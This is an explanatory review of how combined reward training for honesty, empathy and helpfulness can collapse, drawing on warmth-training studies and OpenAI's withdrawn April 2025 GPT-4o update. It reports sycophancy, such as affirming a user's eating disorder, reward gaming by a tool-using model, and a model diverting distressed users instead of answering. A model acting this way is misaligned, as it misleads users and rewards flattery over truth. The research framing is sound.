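# Objective collapse in language models trained for honesty, empathy and helpfulness at once

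## How several training goals can collapse into one kind of response

Developers of chat assistants first train a language model to predict text, then train it to tell the truth, respond to the user's feelings and get the task done. They often pursue these goals together by scoring each response on each goal and merging the scores into a single reward. Training this way can end with some goals sacrificed for others, or with a model that gives nearly everyone the same safe-looking kind of answer. Objective collapse is an umbrella name for both outcomes, not an established technical term.

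The habit of listing an assistant's goals owes much to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), in which Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic defined an aligned AI as "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they were "simple and memorable" and seemed to capture most of what people want. They expected the goals to conflict and the best behaviour to be a compromise. They did not list empathy as a separate goal, but under helpfulness they asked for "appropriate levels of sensitivity, insight, and discretion". In *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025), Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues complain that as the formula spread, so did vague definitions of its terms. They cite an influential 2022 paper whose researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

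### From preferences to a trained model

In preference training, a person or another AI model compares two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score. They usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores (the Bradley-Terry model). If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores a point higher, its chance is about 73%.

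The language model under training is the policy: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Taken too far, this exploits whatever the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it stood before this stage. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write it, training looks for the policy π with the highest average value of

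$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ its score, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. β sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the trained model move further from the reference model. The penalty also helps keep responses varied.

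Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured against the reference model's. The parameter β again controls how close the policy stays to the reference model.

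Training a model on several goals produces several scores, but the algorithm needs one number. Combining the scores is called scalarisation, and it is most often done with a weighted sum. A model can raise such a sum by meeting some goals while failing others. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning after pretraining, gives an example. Its developers rewarded a tool-using model for correct answers, added points for grounding its answers in evidence, and subtracted penalties for cost and redundancy. The reward counted each component independently, so the model could earn the grounding points with a wrong answer. According to the account, the reward described a good agent but didn't require the model to be one.

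Any fixed set of weights also commits the developer to one trade-off. Zhou and colleagues instead train a series of models under different weights to approximate the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. An outcome on the front may still be a poor trade-off between the goals.

### What the scores measure

Researchers score honesty in different ways. *When the Model Said 'No Comment', We Knew Helpfulness Was Dead* (2026) uses TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with known correct and incorrect answers. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) includes MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has expressed elsewhere. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) lets the model answer or abstain, and the penalty in its reward ranges from 0 to 20. *Aligning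 Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) takes an honesty score from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, including helpfulness.

These scores are not interchangeable, since a model might abstain properly on trivia questions and still tell someone with a doomed business that the plan looks promising. The choice of measure also affects whether honesty seems to conflict with other goals. *Alignment for Honesty* (2023) trained models to abstain from some questions and found that their helpfulness ratings stayed about the same, but the helpfulness test consisted of requests such as summaries and creative writing, where abstention matters less. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) compares the outputs of separate helpfulness and honesty heads, with one example where the two goals seem compatible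 and one where they seem to conflict. On a request for a script to find credit card numbers in files, the honesty head avoided a factual mistake and a privacy leak in the helpfulness head's version, and combining the two gave a better answer. Asked what Real Madrid's president thought of Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness head speculated about the player's future, while the honesty head kept to the passage supplied.

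Helpfulness scores mostly come from human or AI preferences and reflect their biases. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an experiment by Wu and Aji in which raters scored answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. A reward model trained on such ratings will reward length and polish as if they were helpfulness. Any goal can be mismeasured in this way. The humour score in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), for instance, comes from a classifier that in practice favours brief, casual replies over long explanations.

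An AI judge with a rubric usually scores empathy. *PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the judge give three marks on a five-point scale: whether the model understood the user's state, whether the reply expressed that understanding, and whether the user would feel understood. It rescales the marks to run from 0 to 1 and takes their harmonic mean, so a single low mark reduces the score more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Marks of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.67 and a harmonic mean of 0.42. The method also penalizes replies that are repetitive, inaccurate or flattering. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) divides empathy into cognitive, affective and proactive parts and reweights them at every turn of the conversation.

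### Why an empathy score may reward only a warm tone

Such designs respond to a known weakness in existing empathy evaluators, which Shi and colleagues note often rely on shallow signs of warmth that are easy to detect and produce. Wang and colleagues illustrate the result with a mother who mentions that her baby is asleep and the house is quiet. A reward based only on the reply's own qualities favours an effusively happy response that would suit almost any user. It doesn't account for the fact that she is tired and wants encouragement.

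Warmth can also displace the help a user came for. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) describes a user who has lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A useful reply acknowledges the fear, then advises filing for unemployment today, working out monthly spending and checking health insurance. An unhelpful reply offers comfort and suggests reaching out to friends. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 responses from 18 models with a deletion test, which removes every purely supportive sentence and checks whether a complete answer remains. On prompts that contained a hard practical constraint, the failure rate ranged from zero for the best model to 37.7% for the worst. Removing warmth would not fix every failure, because some models answered with unrequested problem-solving when users wanted only comfort, in up to 41.9% of cases.

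The most direct evidence of what warmth scores don't measure comes from *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026). They trained a seven-billion-parameter model with simulated users, using each user's final emotional state as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied the share of these users from none to half. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they were at fault, and compared its judgments with the community's verdicts. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users in training, the model cleared at-fault posters of blame three to four percentage points more often. It treated posters who explicitly asked for honesty nearly the same way.

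A standard validation metric did not detect this. Its scores on the same replies changed by −0.084 to +0.018, because it counts a warm reply as validating even if it also names the poster's fault. The experiment used one model family for its main results and simulated users for training, so the size of the effect may differ with real users. But the measurement problem is general, since a metric that measures only tone cannot distinguish flattery from kind criticism.

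### The discouraged user

For example, a discouraged user might describe a bad business plan and ask whether it will work. The model can reply in four ways. It can be blunt, saying that the plan will lose money and explaining why. It can be flattering, praising the idea and the user's courage. It can be bland, observing that every business carries risk and recommending more research. Or it can be kind and candid, acknowledging the discouragement, saying that the plan will fail as it stands, and showing what would have to change.

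| Reply | Honesty | Empathy | Helpfulness | Probability under the reference model | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 10% | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 30% | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Bland | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 59.9% | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Kind and candid | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1% | 2.6 | 0.8 |

All these numbers are invented for illustration; none is a measurement.

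The kind and candid reply ranks highest whether the developer adds the scores or takes the lowest, but the reference model produces it only once in a thousand replies. An algorithm that samples eight replies per prompt would therefore find one on roughly one prompt in 125. On the remaining prompts it compares only the other three kinds of reply, and the blunt one ranks highest if the scores are added, while the bland one does if the lowest score is used.

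The weights matter just as much. If honesty and helpfulness each keep a weight of 1 while the weight on empathy rises, the blunt reply scores highest of the three common replies until that weight reaches 1.75, the bland reply between 1.75 and 2, and the flattering reply above 2. The kind and candid reply would outscore all three until the weight reached 13, but training can reinforce it only if the algorithm samples it. A developer could therefore choose sensible weights and still train the model towards flattery, because the algorithm almost never samples the reply that the weights were meant to reward.

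The flattering reply is also on the Pareto front of these four because it scores 0.1 higher on empathy than the kind and candid reply. The kind and candid reply matches or beats the blunt and bland ones on every goal, so those two are not on the front.

### Three failures that share a name

Researchers use the word "collapse" for at least three different events. Any of them can happen without the others.

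The first is that one goal's score falls while others rise. Researchers call this cross-objective interference when training on a combined score causes it. In the example, suppose training changes the reference model's replies to 60% blunt, 20% flattering and 20% bland. Average honesty rises from 0.48 to 0.68 and helpfulness from 0.51 to 0.72, while empathy falls from 0.65 to 0.42. The replies are no less varied than before, and the most common kind still makes up about 60% of them.

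A real trade-off of this sort can appear even when training targets only one fault. Chen, Shen and Tang (2026), in *Rolling With Resistance*, used DPO to train model counsellors not to confront clients who resist change. On all three models tested, the trained counsellor became worse at keeping the conversation on the client's goal, and it became better attuned to the client on only two. A prompt alone raised attunement without this decline, which suggests that the optimisation caused the decline, not attunement itself. Chen and colleagues use "collapse" only for a reply that does badly on both measures.

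Narrowing to one kind of response, or mode collapse, is a separate problem. If the policy put all its probability on the kind and candid reply, every average would rise, but the model would still have collapsed. If it put everything on the bland reply, honesty would rise to 0.6, while empathy would fall to 0.6 and helpfulness to 0.5. Those changes are small even though the model would now give every discouraged user the same non-answer, so average scores are a poor way to detect narrowing. A small β makes narrowing more likely, because the ideal policy multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(reward/β). Zhang and colleagues saw partial narrowing during training, when endorsement of users who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 0.71 to 0.92.

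The remaining kind of collapse happens inside the training signal. Doubling the weight on empathy in the example gives the flattering and bland replies the same total score, 2.3, although their honesty scores are 0.1 and 0.6. This matters in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular algorithm that samples several replies to a prompt and computes each one's advantage, which is how much better it scored than the group. As *ORPG* (2026) describes it, GRPO combines the rewards before making this comparison, whereas a variant called GDPO normalises the advantage for each reward first. If a group held only flattering and bland replies, every advantage under GRPO would be zero, so the reward would not change the policy. No goal's score would fall and the replies would not become less varied, but the model would learn nothing from the large difference in honesty. Advantages can also vanish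 with a single reward. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes the case in which every sampled answer is wrong and gets the same negative reward, so learning stops.

### Studies closest to the three goals

A search found no study that trains one model on exactly three rewards, for honesty, empathy and helpfulness. Most work on several goals keeps harmlessness or substitutes a goal that is easier to score. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) combines helpfulness and harmlessness with humour. *STAGE* (2026) lists fifteen criteria, including helpfulness, accuracy and candour but not empathy.

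In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) built reward models for therapy chatbots that covered empathy, safety and four other criteria, but not honesty or general helpfulness. In head-to-head comparisons between models, a model trained on empathy alone won 93.6% of the time on empathy and 47.8% on safety. A model trained on both goals with a multi-objective form of DPO won 77.6% on empathy and 62.6% on safety. Empathy fell by 16 points and safety rose by about 15, and neither goal collapsed. This is evidence against the claim that combining goals must ruin one of them, though win rates only measure how a model does relative to the others it was compared with.

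The closest match to training for honesty, empathy and helpfulness at once is an older paper, *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (Williams, 2024). Williams used GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare responses on principles that included helpfulness, factuality, empathy and sycophancy, and trained a separate preference model for each. The scores were then combined into one reward, and people preferred the resulting seven-billion-parameter model to one trained with a single preference model. Williams tried seven ways of combining the scores, from a weighted sum to taking the lowest score, but could not distinguish the differences in their results from noise.

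That finding is weak reassurance. The comparison between rules used GPT-2-medium, a very small model, and GPT-4-Turbo judged which response was better overall. An overall verdict can stay the same while empathy rises and factuality falls. Williams also fitted the weights of the sum to an existing dataset of human preferences. The sycophancy principle was the only one to receive a negative weight, which means people had preferred the more sycophantic responses.

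## Training for warmth and its effect on accuracy

A direct way to test whether empathy and honesty are linked is to train a model for one and measure the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did this with five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They trained the models for warmth, which they define as how far a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, and then counted wrong answers. Nothing in the training rewarded accuracy, so the experiment can show that the two qualities are connected, but not how a model behaves when developers reward both at once.

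The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. The researchers took 1,617 of them, containing 3,667 model responses, and balanced the sample across factual, creative, technical and advice requests, refusals, and other conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o then rewrote each response in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged. The researchers compared 50 rewrites with the originals to check that the facts were the same. They trained the models by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce example responses and uses no reward or preference data.

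The five models all date from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters), Qwen-2.5 (32 billion) and Mistral-Small. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth with a score that compares how probable a text is after phrases like "My friend said" and "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues later checked this score against human judgments of which of two replies was more empathetic, it agreed only 31% of the time, mostly because it rated terse, neutral replies above empathetic ones. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate the outputs, and the raters also found the retrained models warmer.

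The test questions came from four sets: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative), plus 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The models answered in free text, and GPT-4o marked the answers. It was instructed to count an answer as correct if any part of it matched the right one, so a warm model would not have lost marks for padding or hesitation alone.

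### How much accuracy fell

After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on the disinformation questions and 4.9 on TriviaQA. Controlling for differences between models and question sets, Ibrahim and colleagues estimated an average rise of 7.43 points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, so the relative increase was about 60%.

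The researchers then added a personal remark to each question. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately") and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

They also had users state a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. The warm models were already less accurate when users stated no belief, so not all of this gap is sycophancy. In the preprint of the same study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) estimate that the false belief itself added about 3.4 points to the gap.

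The preprint also gives results for each model, and these differ a good deal. The table shows how many percentage points each model's error rate rose after warmth training, averaged over the four question sets.

| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
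| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

Sadness widened the gap sharply in the two Llama models and in Qwen, but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. So the finding that warm models do worst with sad users holds for three of the five models. The 10 to 30 point increase in error rates given in the Nature abstract fits the larger gaps in this table better than the typical gap on plain questions. GPT-4o's increases are all well below that range.

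The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a public summary of the study, gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model invited the user to explore an "intriguing piece of history" and wrote that declassified American documents supported the claim that he escaped. In the preprint, a warm GPT-4o named the Second World War as the deadliest war that the United States stayed out of, then wrote that the United States had played a significant role in it.

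### Four checks on the explanation

A model can get worse after fine-tuning for reasons unrelated to warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks.

The warm models scored about as well as before on two tests of general ability, MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Mistral-Small lost the most accuracy on plain questions, yet its MMLU score stayed at 70.5%. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. These results suggest that the models still had the knowledge but used it less reliably in open-ended conversation, although multiple choice is also an easier way to show knowledge.

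Response length explains little of warmth training's effect on accuracy. The warm models' responses averaged 734 characters, compared with 877 for the original models, and shorter answers were wrong slightly more often, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

For the third check, the researchers trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Depending on the model and condition, error rates ranged from 3 points above the original model's to 13 points below. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The statement in the University of Oxford summary that "warmth itself is the cause" is based on this control.

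Finally, they used a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) to ask models that had not been trained for warmth to be warm. The effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training. In the preprint, the prompt lowered Qwen-32B's accuracy by 4 points on plain questions and by 10 when a sad user stated a false belief. It raised Llama-70B's accuracy by more than 4 points on plain questions but lowered it by nearly 4 when a sad user stated a false belief.

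Shi and colleagues found the same irregularity when they gave a similar prompt to two smaller models. GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA fell from 0.73 to 0.62, though some of the drop may come from correct answers that were worded differently, because they required an exact match with the reference answer. Llama-8B's mathematics score rose from 0.39 to 0.65, perhaps because the long prompt helped it organise its reasoning, but its score on a medical reasoning test halved. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.75 on TriviaQA when the prompt asked for warmth only on emotional topics.

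Ibrahim and colleagues note that their estimates could be too low because they trained their models on ordinary conversations, not the intimate ones that companion apps might use. The estimates could also be too high, because few real messages may combine a personal disclosure with a factual question, and large companies use more elaborate training. The researchers cite a ChatGPT personality update that OpenAI withdrew over sycophancy as a sign that the problem also occurs in real products.

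### The same conversations without the warm tone

Shi and colleagues object that the study lacks an obvious comparison, a model trained on the same conversations with the responses unchanged. If that model also gets worse, the conversations themselves may be the cause.

They rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and prepared three versions. The "no-tone" version kept the original responses. For the warm version, they rewrote the responses using the prompt from the Nature study. For the adaptive version, they matched the tone to the type of request. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and a small DeepSeek-R1) on each version and compared them with the same models without fine-tuning on eleven tests.

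The no-tone models got worse, with Llama's mathematics score falling from 0.39 to 0.25 and DeepSeek's from 0.82 to 0.55. On the three question sets that most resemble those of the Nature study, the no-tone models lost about as much accuracy as the warm ones. Average scores across the three models fell by 7 points on TruthfulQA without the warm tone and 6 with it. They fell by 7 points on TriviaQA and 5 on MedQA, with or without the warm tone. If warmth were the main cause, the warm models should have lost more.

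Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the tests. ShareGPT consists of long, multi-turn chats, while the tests consist of single questions that need a precise answer. On this view, the models lost some of their ability to answer such questions, and would have lost it whatever the tone of the training chats.

However, their tests differ from the Nature study's in important ways. They did not test the no-tone models with sad users, or on factual questions where the user stated a wrong answer. They ran TruthfulQA and MedQA as multiple choice, a format in which Ibrahim and colleagues had also found little damage from warmth. Llama-8B, the one model both teams used, lost almost nothing on plain questions in the Nature study but 13 points with sad users, so a test on plain questions alone would have missed most of the effect there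 too.

A dataset can contain sycophancy even if nobody has rewritten it to sound warm. Yang (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models for sycophancy at every major stage of training and found that it was typically well established before preference training began. The datasets that most strongly activated sycophancy-related patterns inside the models were all supervised fine-tuning sets. Ordinary chat logs could therefore teach some agreeableness by themselves. In Shi and colleagues' results, no-tone training made Qwen and DeepSeek side with the user's stated opinion more often, though Llama did so slightly less. If ordinary chat logs do teach agreeableness, "data shift" and "learned agreeableness" are partly the same explanation.

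### What a cold control and a no-tone control can each show

The cold models in the Nature study were fine-tuned on rewritten versions of the same ShareGPT conversations as the warm models, and they mostly kept their accuracy. Data shift alone therefore seems unlikely to explain the warm models' loss of accuracy.

But the cold style may itself improve accuracy, so cold training is not a neutral comparison. According to the preprint, GPT-4o produced the cold responses by removing the warmth from the already warmed ones, so they had been rewritten twice. The results were terse and direct, which may suit factual questions. Llama-70B's accuracy rose by 4 to 8 points after cold training, so the style seems to have helped it. That benefit could hide any harm from training on the conversations themselves. In the GPT-4o comparison, the cold model may also have changed less than the warm one, because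 cold training was unstable at the warm model's learning rate and the researchers used a lower one.

A no-tone control avoids these problems because it differs from the warm model only in the rewriting, so it is the better way to measure how much damage the warm style adds. It can't show what in the original conversations caused the rest of the damage, which could be their length, their age, the quality of ChatGPT's answers or something else.

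No one has also run both controls on the same model. Ibrahim and colleagues ran the cold control only on their three largest models, while Shi and colleagues ran theirs only on small ones, with ten times as many conversations and twice the learning rate. One would expect heavier training on a smaller model to cause the most forgetting. Both teams could be right, because small models may lose accuracy from almost any heavy fine-tuning on old chat logs, while larger ones may lose it specifically from the warm style. To settle this, researchers would need to compare original, no-tone, cold and warm versions of one large model, all answering in free text, and include prompts from sad and mistaken users.

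### Matching the tone to the question

Shi and colleagues propose adaptive tone as a remedy. Their adaptive data uses a direct tone for facts, mathematics and code, a firm one for correcting users' mistakes, a professional one for medical, legal and safety questions, and a warm one for emotional support. The model should learn when warmth is appropriate.

They tried this on the ShareGPT conversations and on a smaller "task-aligned" set of 4,803 examples, drawn mostly from the training portions of datasets like those in their tests. About 40% of these examples call for a direct tone, 29% for a professional one, 17% for a warm one and 15% for a firm one. GPT-4o wrote two sets of answers to the same prompts, one warm throughout and one with the assigned tones.

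Training on the task-aligned data did far less damage. When all the answers were warm, Llama's mathematics score fell by only 0.01, and its TruthfulQA and TriviaQA scores did not change. This is good evidence that the choice of conversations matters a great deal, but weaker evidence that warmth is harmless, because the honesty scores were worse.

The honesty score comes from MASK. Many of its prompts pressure the model to contradict its beliefs by directly asking for disinformation, such as a persuasive article arguing that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that refuses does not contradict its beliefs, so the score partly measures willingness to write falsehoods on request. The next table shows the change in this score (on a scale from 0 to 1) alongside the change in CounselBench, which scores empathy from 1 to 5 on mental-health questions.

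| Training data | Llama: honesty / empathy | Qwen: honesty / empathy | DeepSeek: honesty / empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT, no-tone | −0.16 / −0.22 | +0.32 / −0.91 | −0.26 / −0.36 |
| ShareGPT, warm | −0.08 / +0.81 | +0.34 / +0.05 | −0.11 / +0.94 |
| ShareGPT, adaptive | +0.20 / −0.11 | +0.37 / −0.79 | +0.04 / −0.23 |
| Task-aligned, warm | −0.23 / +0.14 | −0.09 / −0.39 | −0.13 / +0.09 |
| Task-aligned, adaptive | −0.08 / +0.10 | +0.20 / −0.26 | −0.06 / +0.03 |

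Warm training on the task-aligned data lowered honesty in all three models, by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13. On the 125-prompt test, these drops equal about 29, 11 and 16 prompts. The smallest might be noise, but the direction is the same each time. Shi and colleagues did not train a no-tone model on this data, so their own objection to the Nature study applies here too, that some of the drop might have happened without the warm tone.

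The adaptive models are the best available comparison because they were trained on the same prompts as the warm models, and GPT-4o wrote the answers for both. They were more honest than the warm models by 0.15, 0.29 and 0.07. Training models to be warm everywhere therefore seems to make them somewhat less honest than training them to be warm only where it is appropriate. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o wrote new answers for each set, so the two sets may differ in content as well as tone.

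Adaptive tone is not a full remedy either. No adaptive model improved on both honesty and empathy, although Shi and colleagues write that the method improves both empathy and task-specific reliability. On ShareGPT, adaptive training raised honesty and lowered empathy in every model. With task-aligned data, only Qwen gained honesty, and it lost empathy, while Llama and DeepSeek gained a little empathy and lost some honesty. Oddly, the only one of the fifteen runs to improve both was Qwen trained to be warm throughout on ShareGPT.

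The empathy scores are uncertain because CounselBench has only 100 distinct questions, all about mental health, and a language model grades the answers. Shi and colleagues therefore also compared the task-aligned models using six other evaluators, most of which they had trained themselves. The warm model scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons, while adaptive training had mixed effects.

Adaptive training reduced sycophancy more, but the model still sided with the user about 90% of the time. In the test, the user states an opinion and then asks for the model's. The unmodified Llama model disagreed with the user only 3.7% of the time, and task-aligned adaptive training raised this to 9.6%.

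### Factual questions from emotional users

To test warmth and accuracy in the same message, Shi and colleagues built a benchmark called EMOFACT. They took 1,664 questions from ten of their tests and added a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each, making 13,312 variants. They tested Llama and DeepSeek on these before and after both kinds of task-aligned training.

The warm models did not become much less accurate when users were emotional. Warm Llama's TriviaQA score dropped by 0.05, but the original model's dropped by 0.04, and the warm model's TruthfulQA and MedQA scores hardly changed. This is some evidence against the Nature study's finding that emotion widens the accuracy gap between warm and original models. The test was not a replication, because its training data, answer formats and emotional remarks differed from the study's, and its factual questions did not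 include a wrong answer from the user.

Medical reasoning suffered more, declining in five of the six models. The unmodified Llama model did worst, falling from 0.43 to 0.29. That model sometimes referred an upset user to crisis support without answering the medical question. Task-aligned training reduced this problem, even with a warm tone.

Honesty scores rose in all six models, by 0.05 to 0.24. Shi and colleagues suggest that emotional language makes models more careful. A simpler explanation is that a model that comforts a distressed user may not go on to write the hoax article, and so avoids contradicting itself. Consistent with this, adaptive Llama's honesty rose by 37 points when the emotional sentence came last and by 12 when it came first.

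### How closely warmth and agreement are tied

If warmth and sycophancy overlap inside a model, training for one will tend to produce some of the other. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that they overlap, because people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others, and models learn from human text. Human raters may add to the problem by rewarding warmth over correctness.

Researchers can look for such an overlap by steering, which means pushing a model's internal activations in a direction associated with some trait. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), steering a model away from sycophancy also made it less warm. The effect remained after the researchers removed the component shared by the sycophancy and warmth directions, so it did not come only from how they had drawn those directions.

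The overlap between warmth and compliance varies between models, and training can change it. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a fine-tuning method that made four models both safer and warmer, with a modest drop in MMLU scores. In Llama-8B, the directions for warmth and for compliance with unsafe requests were close together before fine-tuning, which separated them considerably. In Mistral and Qwen, they were already further apart. The result concerns safety rather than factual accuracy, but it suggests that developers can make a model warmer without making it more compliant if the training data separates the two.

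Current models show the same tension between warmth and accuracy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for agreement. They scored sycophancy, meaning whether the model gave in, separately from whether it properly acknowledged the user's feelings. With an ordinary prompt, the models failed the sycophancy test in 26% to 64% of scenarios, but seven of the eight rarely failed on acknowledgment. Almost all the sycophantic failures came after the first reply, so single-question tests like those in the Nature study would miss them.

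When the researchers told the models to put accuracy first, the models became much less sycophantic but also colder. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate on sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, while its failure rate on acknowledging feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. GPT-6 Astra's failure rate fell from 27.4% to 3.1% on sycophancy and rose from 0.9% to 15.5% on acknowledging feelings.

A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth avoided most of this trade-off. On the four models tested, it cut sycophancy by roughly half or more, with at most 2 failures on acknowledgment in 110 scenarios. It reduced sycophancy less than the accuracy prompt did, leaving Gemini at 24.9%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tuned the prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result shows that current models can often be both kind and candid when a developer asks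 for both, and that asking for only one tends to weaken the other.

### Reinforcement learning for empathy

All the training so far consisted of imitating examples. Shi and colleagues also ran one experiment with a reward, which is closer to how objective collapse would arise. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,000 everyday emotional messages, sampling eight replies to each, with a KL penalty of β = 0.01. The reward was mainly PERM's combined empathy score, plus a smaller term for general quality, including accuracy, and a penalty for very long replies.

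After 500 training steps, the empathy score on CounselBench had risen from 3.59 to 3.92, but the TriviaQA score had fallen from 0.35 to 0.29 and the MASK honesty score from 0.26 to 0.20. Resistance to sycophancy, already very low, fell slightly from 3.6% to 3.1%. Mathematics and TruthfulQA scores stayed the same, and coding and MedQA scores improved a little.

The reward included a score for accuracy, but it probably did little to prevent these losses. The judge was a small model with no reference answers, and messages about someone's day contain few facts to get wrong. A model could therefore get a perfect accuracy score without being trained in the kind of recall that TriviaQA tests.

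The experiment is also preliminary. It covers one model and one run, and the drop on MASK amounts to about eight prompts. It had no comparison run with a reward unrelated to empathy, so the data-shift objection applies here too. The result suggests that honesty can fall during empathy training that uses rewards, as well as during training that uses imitation.

The obvious next experiment is to reward a model for both empathy and verified correctness. Shi and colleagues propose this, and Ibrahim and colleagues had already suggested it, along with training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Neither team has tried the combined reward.

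## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. The update used reinforcement learning with several rewards combined, whereas the warmth experiments mostly trained models to imitate examples. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and, at greater length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

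The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced better memory, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

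OpenAI writes that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test reported by Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger. ChatGPT replied with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

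### A new reward for user approval

OpenAI trains its chat models with supervised fine-tuning, then with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. OpenAI says that when choosing these signals, it considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (its published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like them. The goals therefore include honesty and helpfulness. Empathy is not listed, and user approval is only a rough stand-in for it.

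The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". The ratings probably contributed, since users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

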